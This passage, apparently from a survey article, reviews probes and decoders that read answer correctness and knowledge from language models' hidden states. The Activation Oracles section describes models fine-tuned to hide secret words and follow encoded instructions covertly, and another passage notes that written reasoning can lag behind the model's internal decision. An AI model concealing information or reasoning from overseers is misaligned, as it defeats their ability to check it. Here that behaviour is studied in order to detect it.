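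Output probabilities can give much of the same gain in accuracy. CoT-Decoding, an earlier method, weights each path by the gap in probability between the most probable token and the second most probable when the model generates the answer. LoVer's summed scores were on average 2.9 points more accurate than CoT-Decoding in the main experiments. On six other reasoning tasks, such as counting objects and following directions, LoVer averaged 49.3% with Mistral-7B, against 48.2% for CoT-Decoding and 40.1% for the vote.

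Wang and colleagues also removed each constraint in turn, again with Mistral-7B.

| Constraints | GSM8K, sum | GSM8K, maximum | MMLU-Pro, sum | MMLU-Pro, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 53.1 | 50.4 | 41.8 | 40.4 |
| Without negation | 51.8 | 34.8 | 40.1 | 37.4 |
| Without equal scores | 52.8 | 44.2 | 41.8 | 40.0 |
| Without exactly one true answer | 50.0 | 38.1 | 38.2 | 35.4 |

Without the one-answer loss, the probe tended to output 1 for every "true" copy and 0 for every "false" copy. It could do this from the added sentence alone. CCS blocks this shortcut by normalising the two groups of vectors separately. LoVer blocks it with the one-answer loss, because outputs of 1 for all M answers sum to M instead of 1.

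The paper calls the effect of the equal-answer constraint minimal, which is true of summed scores. But on GSM8K, removing the constraint lowers the maximum from 50.4% to 44.2%, eliminating nearly all of its lead over the vote.

### Right answers reached by bad reasoning

Suppose one reasoning path simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, and another divides both numbers by 16. Both get the correct answer, 1/4, but the first method is invalid. Outputs of 0.2 and 0.9 would reflect the quality of the two arguments, but the equal-answer loss penalises their squared difference, 0.49, so training pushes the two outputs together. Training also pushes together the outputs for a careful solution with an error in its last line and a nonsensical one that happens to end in the same number.

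Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It matters little when choosing an answer, because the added sentence is about the answer and not the argument. But a high LoVer score is not evidence that the reasoning is sound.

Frontier models sometimes give right answers in solutions that contain false steps. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They combined the judgments of physicists and language models to label the answer and the first false step separately. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were right with no false step, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but contained a false step, which is 16% of all right answers. The argument for the answer failed substantively in only two of those 24, so most of the errors were slips that the answer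 didn't depend on.

### Following a reasoning model as it writes

Reasoning models produce long texts in which they reach an answer, check it and try another approach. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether the correctness of the current answer can be read from the hidden states. They split each text where words such as "wait" or "alternatively" mark a new attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, extracted the answer from each piece and compared it with the known answer. They used these labels to train a probe that predicts whether the answer is right from the last-layer hidden state at the end of each piece. In many cases a linear probe was enough.

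For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Its probabilities were also well calibrated, so about 80% of the answers it rated 80% likely to be right were right. The probe transferred well to GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.83. On AIME, a harder competition, the AUROC fell to 0.76, and the predicted probabilities were off by 28 percentage points on average. On logic puzzles, the AUROC was 0.63.

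The hidden states contained some of this information before the model had written the answer. A tenth of the way through a piece, a probe predicted with 65% accuracy whether the answer would be right, and accuracy rose to 79% by the end. About 77% of the answers were right, so always predicting "right" would have matched most of these accuracies. But the training loss gave extra weight to the rarer wrong answers, which makes AUROC the fairer measure.

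Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model early, once the probe's output exceeded 0.85. This saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%. The model thus often kept writing after its hidden states indicated a right answer, so it seems to make little use of that information. *ChainSearch* (2026), a study of reasoning on a synthetic task, criticises the probe for reading only the last layer. It also points out that MATH was public before developers trained these models, so the probe may partly detect whether the model has memorised the answer.

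Other probes predict which answer the model will give, not whether it is right. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes decode the final answer to multiple-choice questions well before the written reasoning ends. In one example, a probe predicted the answer with very high confidence from the first step, while the model wrote that it needed to recall a term. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses probes to find when a model has settled on its answer. Stopping the reasoning there reduced accuracy less than stopping at a fixed point, especially on long problems.

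Such probes show that written reasoning can lag behind the model's internal state, but a model can also settle early on a wrong answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) also cautions that an answer may be readable from the hidden states because the model is about to write it down, even if it has not yet decided on it.

### Predicting failure and finding the error

A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), treats judging final answers and finding faulty steps as different abilities that need separate tests. A probe trained only on final answers has no direct reason to find faulty steps. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, make this precise for the common practice of giving every step of a solution the same label. Let Y be 1 if the final answer is right and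 0 if it is wrong, and let h₁ to hₜ be the hidden states of the steps so far. The output that minimises the loss at step t is

E[Y | h₁, …, hₜ]

The ideal output is the probability that the solution will end in a right answer, given the hidden states up to that point. If a model makes a sign error but corrects such errors nine times in ten, the ideal output just after the error is 0.9. If the model almost always fails on a certain kind of problem, the ideal output is close to zero even after a flawless first step.

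In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to predict whether a solution by Qwen2.5-3B would have a wrong answer. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.72 for CCS on the same hidden states and 0.82 for agreement among five samples. The model's stated confidence reached only 0.67, because it was nearly as high for wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5 on average) as for right ones (4.87). The probe therefore detects information that the model's stated confidence leaves out, but that information is still about how likely the answer is to be right.

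The probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 using only the hidden state of the first step, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used the text of that step. According to the paper, no error has appeared in the text at that point, so the probe must be detecting something that precedes the error, such as an unpromising approach or a problem that is hard for the model.

To rule out difficulty as the explanation, Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For the 3-billion-parameter model, wrong solutions had an average error score of 0.48 and right ones 0.28, though only 18 problems had solutions of both kinds. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the difference was only 0.05, and for a reasoning model, right solutions had a slightly higher average error score than wrong ones.

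Choosing among solutions to the same problem is a stricter test. With 12 solutions from Qwen2.5-3B for each problem, the probe's choice was right for 62% of problems, a random choice for 56% and the majority vote for 75%. At least one of the 12 was right for 88% of problems, so a better probe could have beaten the vote by up to 13 points. Much of the probe's high AUROC probably comes from separating hard problems from easy ones, which does not help it choose between solutions to the same problem.

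Probes can detect faulty steps when trained on examples of them. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors in chains of arithmetic, for example by adding one to an intermediate result or multiplying it by ten. A linear probe separated corrupted chains from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model they tested, and it also worked on kinds of error it was not trained on. Yet the same probe was close to chance at predicting which corrupted chains would end in a wrong answer. The planted errors were probably easier to detect than a model's own, because the numbers plainly did not follow from the step before.

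A model's own errors in a long solution are much harder to find. Subhnil and colleagues located them by sampling continuations from many points in wrong solutions by two Qwen3 models, one with four billion parameters and one with eight billion. If some continuations reach the right answer from one point but almost none do from a later point, a step in between has made the solution unrecoverable. They call a failed solution a "near miss" if it never passes such a point, so another attempt could still succeed.

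The probe for final answers had an AUROC of 0.81 on both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. On the larger model, the probe most often rated wrong solutions as likely to be correct when a single step had made an otherwise workable solution unrecoverable. It gave 81% of these solutions at least a 50% probability of being correct, compared with 47% of the near misses.

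A probe trained to point to the fatal step did no better than a rule that used only the length of the solution and always guessed a late step. On the smaller model, the probe came within two steps of the right place for 46.3% of solutions, and the rule did so for 46.9%. The labels are noisy because each estimate uses at most 16 continuations. An average of several probes beat the rule by 2.6 points in one of two versions, so the hidden states may contain more information about the error than a single probe recovered.

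Solutions with a right answer but a flawed argument directly test whether a probe tracks the correctness of the reasoning. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, made such solutions to maths problems by deleting a needed step, shuffling the steps, removing a premise from the question or having a model write a circular argument. They then asked nine reasoning models to grade the solutions. The best, Claude Fable 5, marked down 83% of the flawed solutions, and GPT-5 marked down 52%. On a set of easier problems, 195 people recruited online marked down 75%.

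Sun and colleagues also trained linear probes for valid reasoning on open-weight models. The probes detected validity to some extent, but they did not reliably classify flawed solutions with right answers as invalid. The researchers then replaced the hidden states of the right final answer with those of a wrong one, which often changed both the model's verdict on the solution and its internal representation of whether the reasoning was valid. The probes therefore measure something that depends partly on the answer, even though their labels were about the reasoning.

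## Supervised probes on numbers and free-form answers

A probe trained with labels needs no consistency constraint, because the training loss can measure how far the probe's output is from the right answer. This works in much the same way whether the answer is "yes", a year or the name of a company. Labels also determine which end of the probe's scale means true. However, the probe may learn only what its labellers believe, including their mistakes. On questions nobody can answer, it can help only if what it learned from answerable questions generalizes to them.

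### Reading a number

Numbers are the easiest case because public databases hold labels for so many of them. The simplest regression probe computes w·h + b from a hidden state h, where w is a list of weights and b a constant. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) fits such a probe to the last token of a number written in the text, by minimising

Σ (w·h + b − log₂ x)² + ‖w‖²

where x is the number's value. The logarithm makes errors proportional. An output that is too high by 1 means an estimate twice the true value, whether that value is ten or ten million. The last term penalises large weights, which keeps the probe from fitting accidents of the training set.

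If a linear probe fails to find a number in a model's representations, the number may still be there in another form. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) compared four probes on the vectors that models assign to whole numbers before the first layer. The one built from sine waves consistently beat linear regression. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) uses a circular probe for the digits in three-digit arithmetic. It projects the hidden state onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle, so that 9 lies next to 0. In the deeper layers, the circular probe recovered the model's output with high accuracy, while linear probes did poorly.

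These numbers were in the prompt or followed from it by arithmetic, whereas a birth year has to come from what the model learned in training. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) asked models for the birth years of celebrities and the populations of cities and countries, then fitted a regression probe to the hidden state at the question mark. The probe was scored on how steadily its output rises with the true value. For an eight-billion-parameter model called Llamba, it scored 0.84 on birth years and 0.63 on populations. The paper attributes the difference to the fact that populations change and people often quote them roughly. But the order was reversed for the one-billion-parameter version, with scores of 0.03 on birth years and 0.62 on populations.

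A probe can read a year accurately from a direction that the model does not use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests for this with 8,000 prompts about people born between 1900 and 1999. A probe predicts the true birth year from the last token of the person's name, at layer 8 of Llama-2-7B. The model then completes a sentence ending in "was born in 19", and its answer is summarised as the expected decade:

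E[d] = Σ d · P(d)

If the model gives the digit 4 a probability of 0.7 and the digit 5 a probability of 0.3, the expected decade is 4.3. Pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction should change the expected decade. Earlier work had found a direction that does change it, so a probe whose direction has no effect has the wrong direction. According to the paper's subtitle, probes trained without a penalty on their weights tend to find directions that have no effect. Such probes would pass Herrmann and Levinstein's test of accuracy but fail their test of use.

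*Revealing economic facts* describes a transfer method that improves estimates of an economic variable without any labelled values for that variable. This is closer to the situation with questions people cannot check, although the improvement could only be measured against existing statistics.

### A forecast and its uncertainty

The labels can also come from the model itself. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) asked Llama-2-7B to continue series of numbers and sampled 100 continuations of each. They trained a probe to predict the mean, median and spread of those samples from hidden states computed before the model wrote anything. This is difficult because Llama-2-7B writes one digit at a time, so the size of a number is often not settled until the model finishes writing it.

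The probe takes the last token's hidden states from the final eight layers as input. One small network classifies the order of magnitude and another estimates the rescaled value, so 347 is treated as 3.47 × 10². Without this split, the largest numbers would dominate the training loss.

The probe got the order of magnitude right more than 90% of the time. On series with values between −1 and 1, it predicted the model's average forecast with a mean squared error of 0.006, or a typical error of about 0.08. Using the average of the series as the prediction gave a mean squared error of 0.035, and using its last value gave 0.087.

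To recover the uncertainty, Piskorz and colleagues trained the probe to output seven quantiles. The 95% quantile, for instance, is the value that 95% of the samples fall below. For a quantile level τ, a predicted value q and a sample y, the loss is

max( τ(y − q), (1 − τ)(q − y) )

With τ = 0.95 and q = 10, a sample of 12 gives a loss of 1.9, while a sample of 8 gives a loss of only 0.1. The average loss is lowest when one sample in twenty lies above q. The resulting intervals were well calibrated on synthetic data, where those meant to contain 90% of the samples contained between 90.5% and 91.3%.

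The probes' 90% intervals were less reliable on real series, such as counts of births or air passengers. They contained 88.5% of the samples when the training data included other series from the same 31 collections, 82.1% for collections left out of training, and 67.7% when the probe was trained only on synthetic series. Piskorz and colleagues suspect that the main reason is the range of magnitudes, since the values ran from thousandths to tens of trillions.

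Labels drawn from the model's own samples are available for any question, including those people cannot answer. But they train the probe to predict what the model would say, and an interval that contains 95% of the model's samples can still miss the true value. The probe's forecast of the next number in the series had a squared error of 0.0562 against the true value, while the average of the model's samples had an error of 0.0555. The probe saved the computation needed to draw roughly 20 to 25 samples, but it found no information that was missing from the outputs. Testing whether hidden states hold more information than the outputs requires training and testing the probe on true answers.

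### The Inside-Out study

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) does this for short free-form answers. It begins with a definition of knowledge that does not depend on one particular reply. Take a question, a set of plausible answers and any method of scoring them. The model's knowledge according to that method is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

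K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is ranked correctly and 0 otherwise. A model has hidden knowledge if a scoring method that uses its internal states gives a clearly higher K than every method that uses only its output probabilities.

One of the questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are the scores for Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters:

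| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

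Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs, and only the probe ranks all eight correctly. Its highest score is 0.465, so it would reject every answer if used as a yes-no classifier with a cutoff of 0.5. Perfect knowledge in this sense requires only that every correct answer score higher than every incorrect one, even if the scores leave considerable doubt about each answer.

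The study uses about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, each with a single answer that is hard to guess. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues took the model's most probable reply and sampled 1,000 more. They added the answer from the database when it was not among these replies, which was the case for 64% of questions. A larger model from another family judged which answers were correct, and its accuracy was above 99% when checked by hand.

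The probe is a linear classifier that takes as input the hidden state for a question together with a candidate answer. It is trained on 2,000 questions the model answered correctly, each paired with a wrong answer sampled from the same model. If the correct answers came from questions the model knew and the wrong ones from questions it didn't, the probe could learn to detect whether the model knows the subject, which wouldn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

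Gekhman and colleagues compared the probe with three scores based on outputs: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of calling the answer correct when asked. The last was always the best of the three. The probe beat it for all three models on all four kinds of question, by a relative 40% on average (a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70, for example, would be a gap of 40%). The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and only 14% for Llama. It was 12.5% in a smaller experiment on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, which used 200 samples per question.

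### Answers that the model ranks first and never writes

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer to these answers, the probe ranked it above every wrong one for 9% of all questions. For 7.2% of all questions, it did so even though the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

In these cases, the probe ranked a very improbable answer first. This suggests that it hadn't simply learned to rank probable answers highly, which was a possibility because its correct training examples were the model's most probable replies.

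Such knowledge is hard to use. The table shows how often the top-ranked sampled answer was correct, averaged over the three models.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model's most probable reply, token by token | 21.2% |
| Majority vote over the samples | 22.0% |
| Highest probability of being written | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the correct answer added to the list | 32.0% |
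| A perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

The probe gained 2.5 points over the ordinary reply. Most of the larger gain, to 32.0%, depended on a database that supplied answers the model never wrote. If people cannot answer a question, nobody can add the correct answer to the list when the model leaves it out. The comparison with a perfect choice also shows that the probe often failed to pick a correct answer that was on the list, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

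### Does a trained probe reveal knowledge or add it?

A probe could add knowledge by learning facts from its training set. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by allowing no subject or answer to appear in both the training and test questions. They also trained classifiers on the text alone, using either word frequencies or the model's input vectors averaged over the text. With one right and one wrong answer per question, these classifiers scored between 49.1% and 50.9% on the test set. The probe scored 64.0%, so its training set did not supply the answers.

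A simple probe also seems unable to work out the truth from arbitrary vectors. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe to tell true from false statements about animals. The probes' AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four when the model had its real weights.

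Labels give a probe practice at the task. In *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), a linear probe on GPT-J, an open model from 2021, classified factual claims with 71.0% accuracy, against 50.4% for the model's own outputs. But the probe had been trained on many labelled examples and the model had been given none. After GPT2-XL, a smaller model, was fine-tuned on the same kind of examples, its answers were more accurate than the probe's by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 points on factual claims. The probe was 1.7 points more accurate on general yes-no questions. Much of what the probe detected could therefore also be obtained from the model's outputs after fine-tuning.

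Liu and colleagues also found that when the probe and the output disagreed, at least one of them usually had low confidence, and the probe's advantage came largely from better calibrated probabilities. Only one of three datasets had many cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong, and the probe also made many mistakes on that dataset. Averaging the two often did better than either alone. On science questions with GPT-J, the average scored 90.5%, the probe 88.6% and the outputs 84.1%. Adding the outputs would not have helped if the hidden-state probe already contained everything they did.

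The size of a probe's lead also depends on what it is compared with. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) derived a direction from fifty labelled questions and used it to choose among answers. This beat choosing by the model's probability of writing each answer by up to 32 points on science and exam questions, and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. The October 2026 version is nevertheless titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. One reason for caution is that a better output-based method might have narrowed the lead, since in *Inside-Out* the probability of writing an answer was always a weaker score than asking the model whether the answer is correct.

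The same doubt applies to the 40% gap in *Inside-Out*. Gekhman and colleagues call their result a lower bound because a better probe might find more, but a better prompt might also narrow the gap. Their prompt contained no worked examples, and they did not fine-tune the models to judge answers. There is good evidence that these models held information about correct answers that ordinary sampling didn't bring out, but it is less certain how much of that information requires a probe to extract.

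### Text that models write themselves

Sentences are harder to label than names, so early studies built them from templates. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) criticises a widely used set of true and false statements from 2023. Most of the false ones have a random value swapped in, as in the claim that hydrogen has the atomic number 34. A probe may reject such a sentence because it is odd, which would not show that the model has compared it with the facts. The errors that models make themselves are plausible and rarely look like this.

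The 2023 study included a small test on self-generated text, which Servedio and colleagues reproduced. Meta's OPT-6.7b wrote sentences that followed on from true statements, and three people checked each one, leaving 245 usable sentences. A probe trained on the template statements classified them with 64% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.77. Giving OPT a few labelled examples and asking it for a verdict yielded about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

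An AUROC of 0.77 with an accuracy of only 64% suggests that the probe ranked sentences fairly well but used the wrong cutoff. A cutoff tuned on some of the new sentences averaged 0.89 and raised accuracy to 73%, so the original cutoff had labeled far too many of OPT's sentences as true. The best layer also changed. It was layer 20 of 32 on template statements, but the last few layers worked best on OPT's own text, and layer 16 reached only 56% there. Correcting either the cutoff or the layer requires labels for the new kind of text.

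Servedio and colleagues then built harder datasets. For one, they chose at random among all possible false versions of a statement, giving more weight to versions to which the model under study assigned a higher probability. They kept a fact only if the model also assigned a fairly high probability to the true version, since a model can hardly detect an error about something it never learned. A second dataset uses the model's own answers to quiz questions. Results on two open models only partly confirmed the earlier findings, and Servedio and colleagues conclude that generalising to model-generated text "remains challenging".

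A single score from the last token of a long answer does not show where the error is. A probe applied at every token could in principle score each claim, but it would need equally detailed labels. Labeling every token with the verdict on the whole answer would repeat the problem with reasoning paths, where a probe trained on outcomes learned to predict failure but not to find the faulty step. Detailed labels take a lot of work, as the use of three judges for 245 single sentences suggests, and they require people who can check every claim.

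### From simple statements to questions and compound claims

An easier approach is to train a probe on statements that anyone can check and apply it elsewhere. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple claims about six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, and tested them on other forms of claim. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probes also worked on claims joined by "and" and, less well on three of the topics, on claims joined by "or". This was a weak test, however, because they counted any AUROC above 0.5 (better than chance) as a success, and the facts in the compound claims had all appeared in training.

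The tests on questions are more informative, because the facts were new. The probes transferred to MMLU's exam questions and to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. Putting wrong worked examples into the MMLU prompt made almost no difference, so the probes' scores seemed to depend on the final answer, with the rest serving as context. Probes trained on MMLU generally did worse than those trained on simple statements. This suggests that clear examples can be more useful than examples that resemble the target, which is encouraging for a labeller.

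Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter answers. Llama-3.1-8B's sampled answers to TriviaQA were right 55.3% of the time. The probe accepted 80.3% of them, and 64.1% of the accepted answers were right. The filter therefore kept about 93% of the right answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones. It is useful for improving average accuracy but too weak for deciding whether to trust a particular answer. They did not test long answers. They also note that a truth probe probably captures the overlap between facts and widely held human beliefs, and labels from simple statements cannot separate the two.

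Tests on negated statements show how easily one can misjudge whether a probe transfers. Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones. Bao and colleagues attribute such failures to weak models: the probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six with the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 chat model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, point to the layer the probe reads. In layers 4 to 10 of the eight-billion-parameter chat model, a probe trained on plain statements had an AUROC near zero on negated ones, meaning that it reliably called true statements false. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Bao and colleagues read that model at layer 13 and its base version at layer 12, near where this change occurs, so some of the failures they attribute to the model may come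 from the choice of layer.

Poulis and colleagues then raised the difficulty while keeping the subject the same. Their simplest statements place one city in a country. Others negate such a claim or join two of them, and the harder ones give the number of cities on a list that are in a given country. These harder statements don't require more obscure knowledge, but the model has to count.

Probes trained on the simplest statements transferred well to negated and joined statements, and fairly well to lists of two cities, which the model can handle by checking both without counting. They did much worse on lists of five. Even a probe trained on the two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city lists, close to guessing, while a probe trained on the five-city lists themselves reached 0.82. So the hidden states still contain the information when the model has to count, but in a direction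 that labels from easier statements do not identify.

Probes trained and tested on lists of two cities were almost perfect. Those for lists of three were much less accurate, and accuracy changed little beyond that for lists of four or five. Similarly, probes trained on equations with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on equations with three. Asking the model whether the statement was correct improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts, but not to the harder counting tasks.

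Longer lists make longer sentences, so Poulis and colleagues cannot rule out that sentence length explains part of the drop. They also did not check whether the models could answer the counting questions when asked. The largest model had nine billion parameters, and a larger one might count more easily and represent the result in the same way as a simple fact.

Their measurements also show why labels help on such tasks. At layer 25, the truth direction accounted for 17% of the variation in hidden states for simple statements about cities, and 29% when two statements were joined. For the five-city lists, it accounted for only 1.1%, while the largest direction unrelated to it accounted for 43%. A label-free method that looks for prominent features would probably miss the truth direction in the lists unless contrast pairs removed most of the other variation. A supervised probe can find it if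 someone has counted the cities to label the examples.

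## Decoders that put hidden states into words

A probe is limited to the question it was trained on, and a probe that ranks answers needs someone to supply them. An activation decoder avoids both limits in principle. It is a language model that takes another model's hidden states as input and describes them, or answers questions about them, in ordinary language. It could name Canberra without anyone listing Canberra as a candidate answer. The earliest decoders had no special training. Patchscopes, for example, copies a hidden state into the prompt of the same model, which then continues the text. These methods are often brittle because a model's middle-layer states are quite different from the inputs it normally receives. Later decoders are trained to interpret such states.

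### LatentQA

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a decoder on hidden states paired with questions and answers. To make each example, they put an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" before an ordinary message and recorded the hidden states at layer 15 of a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the instructions and conversations, then questions and answers about each one, for example about how the assistant will speak. The instruction gives the model some information in 8,703 of the dataset's 16,732 items, sets a goal in 4,670 and assigns a persona in 3,359.

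The decoder starts as a copy of the target model. It receives the hidden states at its lowest layer, followed by the question, and training maximises the log-probability of the written answer:

Σ log P(aₜ | hidden states, question, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

where aₜ is token t of the answer. If the decoder always received the hidden states of the instruction, it could simply copy the instruction's words. In part of the data, Pan and colleagues therefore withheld those states and supplied only the ones that came after. These still carry traces of the instruction, because a language model uses earlier tokens when it computes later states.

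They first tested the decoder on facts about a named subject. It received the hidden states of a phrase like "players such as LeBron James" and had to name the sport the person plays. The table gives accuracy averaged over the first 15 layers.

| Question | Linear probe | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 17.7% | 24.3% | 86.9% |
| Country a food comes from | 5.1% | 36.2% | 68.9% |
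| Position an athlete plays | 75.9% | 51.0% | 65.2% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 53.8% | 28.9% | 90.4% |
| Company behind a product | 58.9% | 28.0% | 71.5% |
| Constellation of a star | 17.5% | 24.6% | 39.2% |

On average, the decoder beat the probes by 32.2 points, although only the probes had training data for each question. But the decoder is a version of Llama 3 and has learned which sport LeBron James plays. If it can recover his name from the hidden state, it can supply the sport from its own weights. The results therefore show that the hidden states identify the subject, but not that they also contain the fact about the subject.

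A second test checked whether the decoder could recover information that was absent from the text whose hidden states it received. A hidden instruction told the model to pretend to be a famous person, and the decoder received only the states of the user's message. GPT-4 then used the decoder's answers to identify the person. With 25 scientists to choose from, this was 18.7 points more accurate than giving GPT-4 the visible conversation, including the model's reply. With an easier list of people, the gap was 2.7 points. The decoder thus recovered information that a reader could not reliably infer from the conversation, although it was in the target model's prompt.

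The training answers describe the conversation, but nobody checked that the hidden states contained the same information. When the hidden states lack that information, training rewards the decoder for making up plausible answers. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used the same approach with about a million training examples and a wider range of tasks. An oracle's prompt contains the layer number, one placeholder for each hidden state and a question in free text. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each state v to the oracle's own state h at the matching placeholder:

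h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives v the same length as h, so states from different layers arrive at a similar strength.

The largest part of the training data, 600,000 examples, needs no labels. The oracle receives hidden states from a stretch of text and must predict the words just before or after it. Another 64,000 examples come from the LatentQA data. The remaining 336,000 are yes-no questions with known answers, drawn equally from seven datasets on topics such as sentiment and verb tense. One of these consists of true and false statements, with questions such as "Is this statement true?" The oracle is therefore a supervised method for judging truth. It learned from statements that people could check, so its answers about statements they can't check depend on easy-to-hard transfer.

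The main tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. In one set, each model hints at a secret word but never states it. Asked for the word, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In another set, the model follows an encoded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52%. The oracles equalled or beat the best alternative on three of four such tasks, even when the alternatives included methods that don't read internals. One such method had the model continue a user's message that began "The secret is", so part of this information was available without reading hidden states.

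All such tests have a problem with text inversion, in which an oracle may reconstruct the input text from the hidden states and answer from that text, as any reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. To rule it out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people and took hidden states from a prompt containing only a person's name. The person's favourite food was then in the model's weights but not in the text. When asked about such facts, oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without training. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

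The fine-tuned open models were right more than 80% of the time when asked the same kind of question directly, so the oracles missed most of what the models could state. However, the models' accuracy fell nearly to chance when the questions were put in yes-no form. This is a problem for both the yes-no method and oracles, because these models could recall a fact without being able to recognise it as correct.

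An oracle also answers when it has little evidence. Karvonen and colleagues did not train theirs to express uncertainty, and they report that it often guesses wrong. A question can itself suggest an answer. If a researcher asks whether the model takes the user to be Russian, "yes" is a plausible reply whatever the hidden state contains.

### Training a natural language autoencoder

A decoder that describes a state without being asked anything specific has no such cue. This is one argument for natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. In an NLA, one language model, the verbaliser, turns a hidden state into a description, and another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector. Nobody has to know what the state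 contains, because the reconstructed vector is compared with the original state.

Training starts with a warm start, followed by a loop of four steps.

1. For the warm start, the researchers cut ordinary texts at random points and record the target model's hidden state at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each text and describes the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the states, and the reconstructor learns to produce the states from the summaries. A forum post, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, puts the number of texts at about 500,000.
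2. In the main phase, the verbaliser receives a new hidden state h in place of one token of its prompt and writes several descriptions z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target model's layers up to the one that produced h, reads each description without seeing h. A learned linear map with a constant turns its final state into a rebuilt vector ĥ.
4. Each description earns a reward that rises as ĥ gets closer to h. Reinforcement learning makes the better descriptions of each state more probable.
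5. The reconstructor also adjusts its weights to bring ĥ closer to h for the same descriptions, and the loop returns to step 2.

The basic reward is the negative squared distance:

r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) explains that both vectors have length one in the released version, so the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 cos(h, ĥ). A description whose rebuilt vector has a cosine of 0.9 with the original earns a reward of −0.2, and one with a cosine of 0.7 earns −0.6. Training therefore makes the first description more likely. A penalty also keeps the verbaliser's wording close to what it learned in the warm start.

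Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean of all the states. If the states lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the rebuilt vectors miss by 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training reached 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models.

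### What the first autoencoders found

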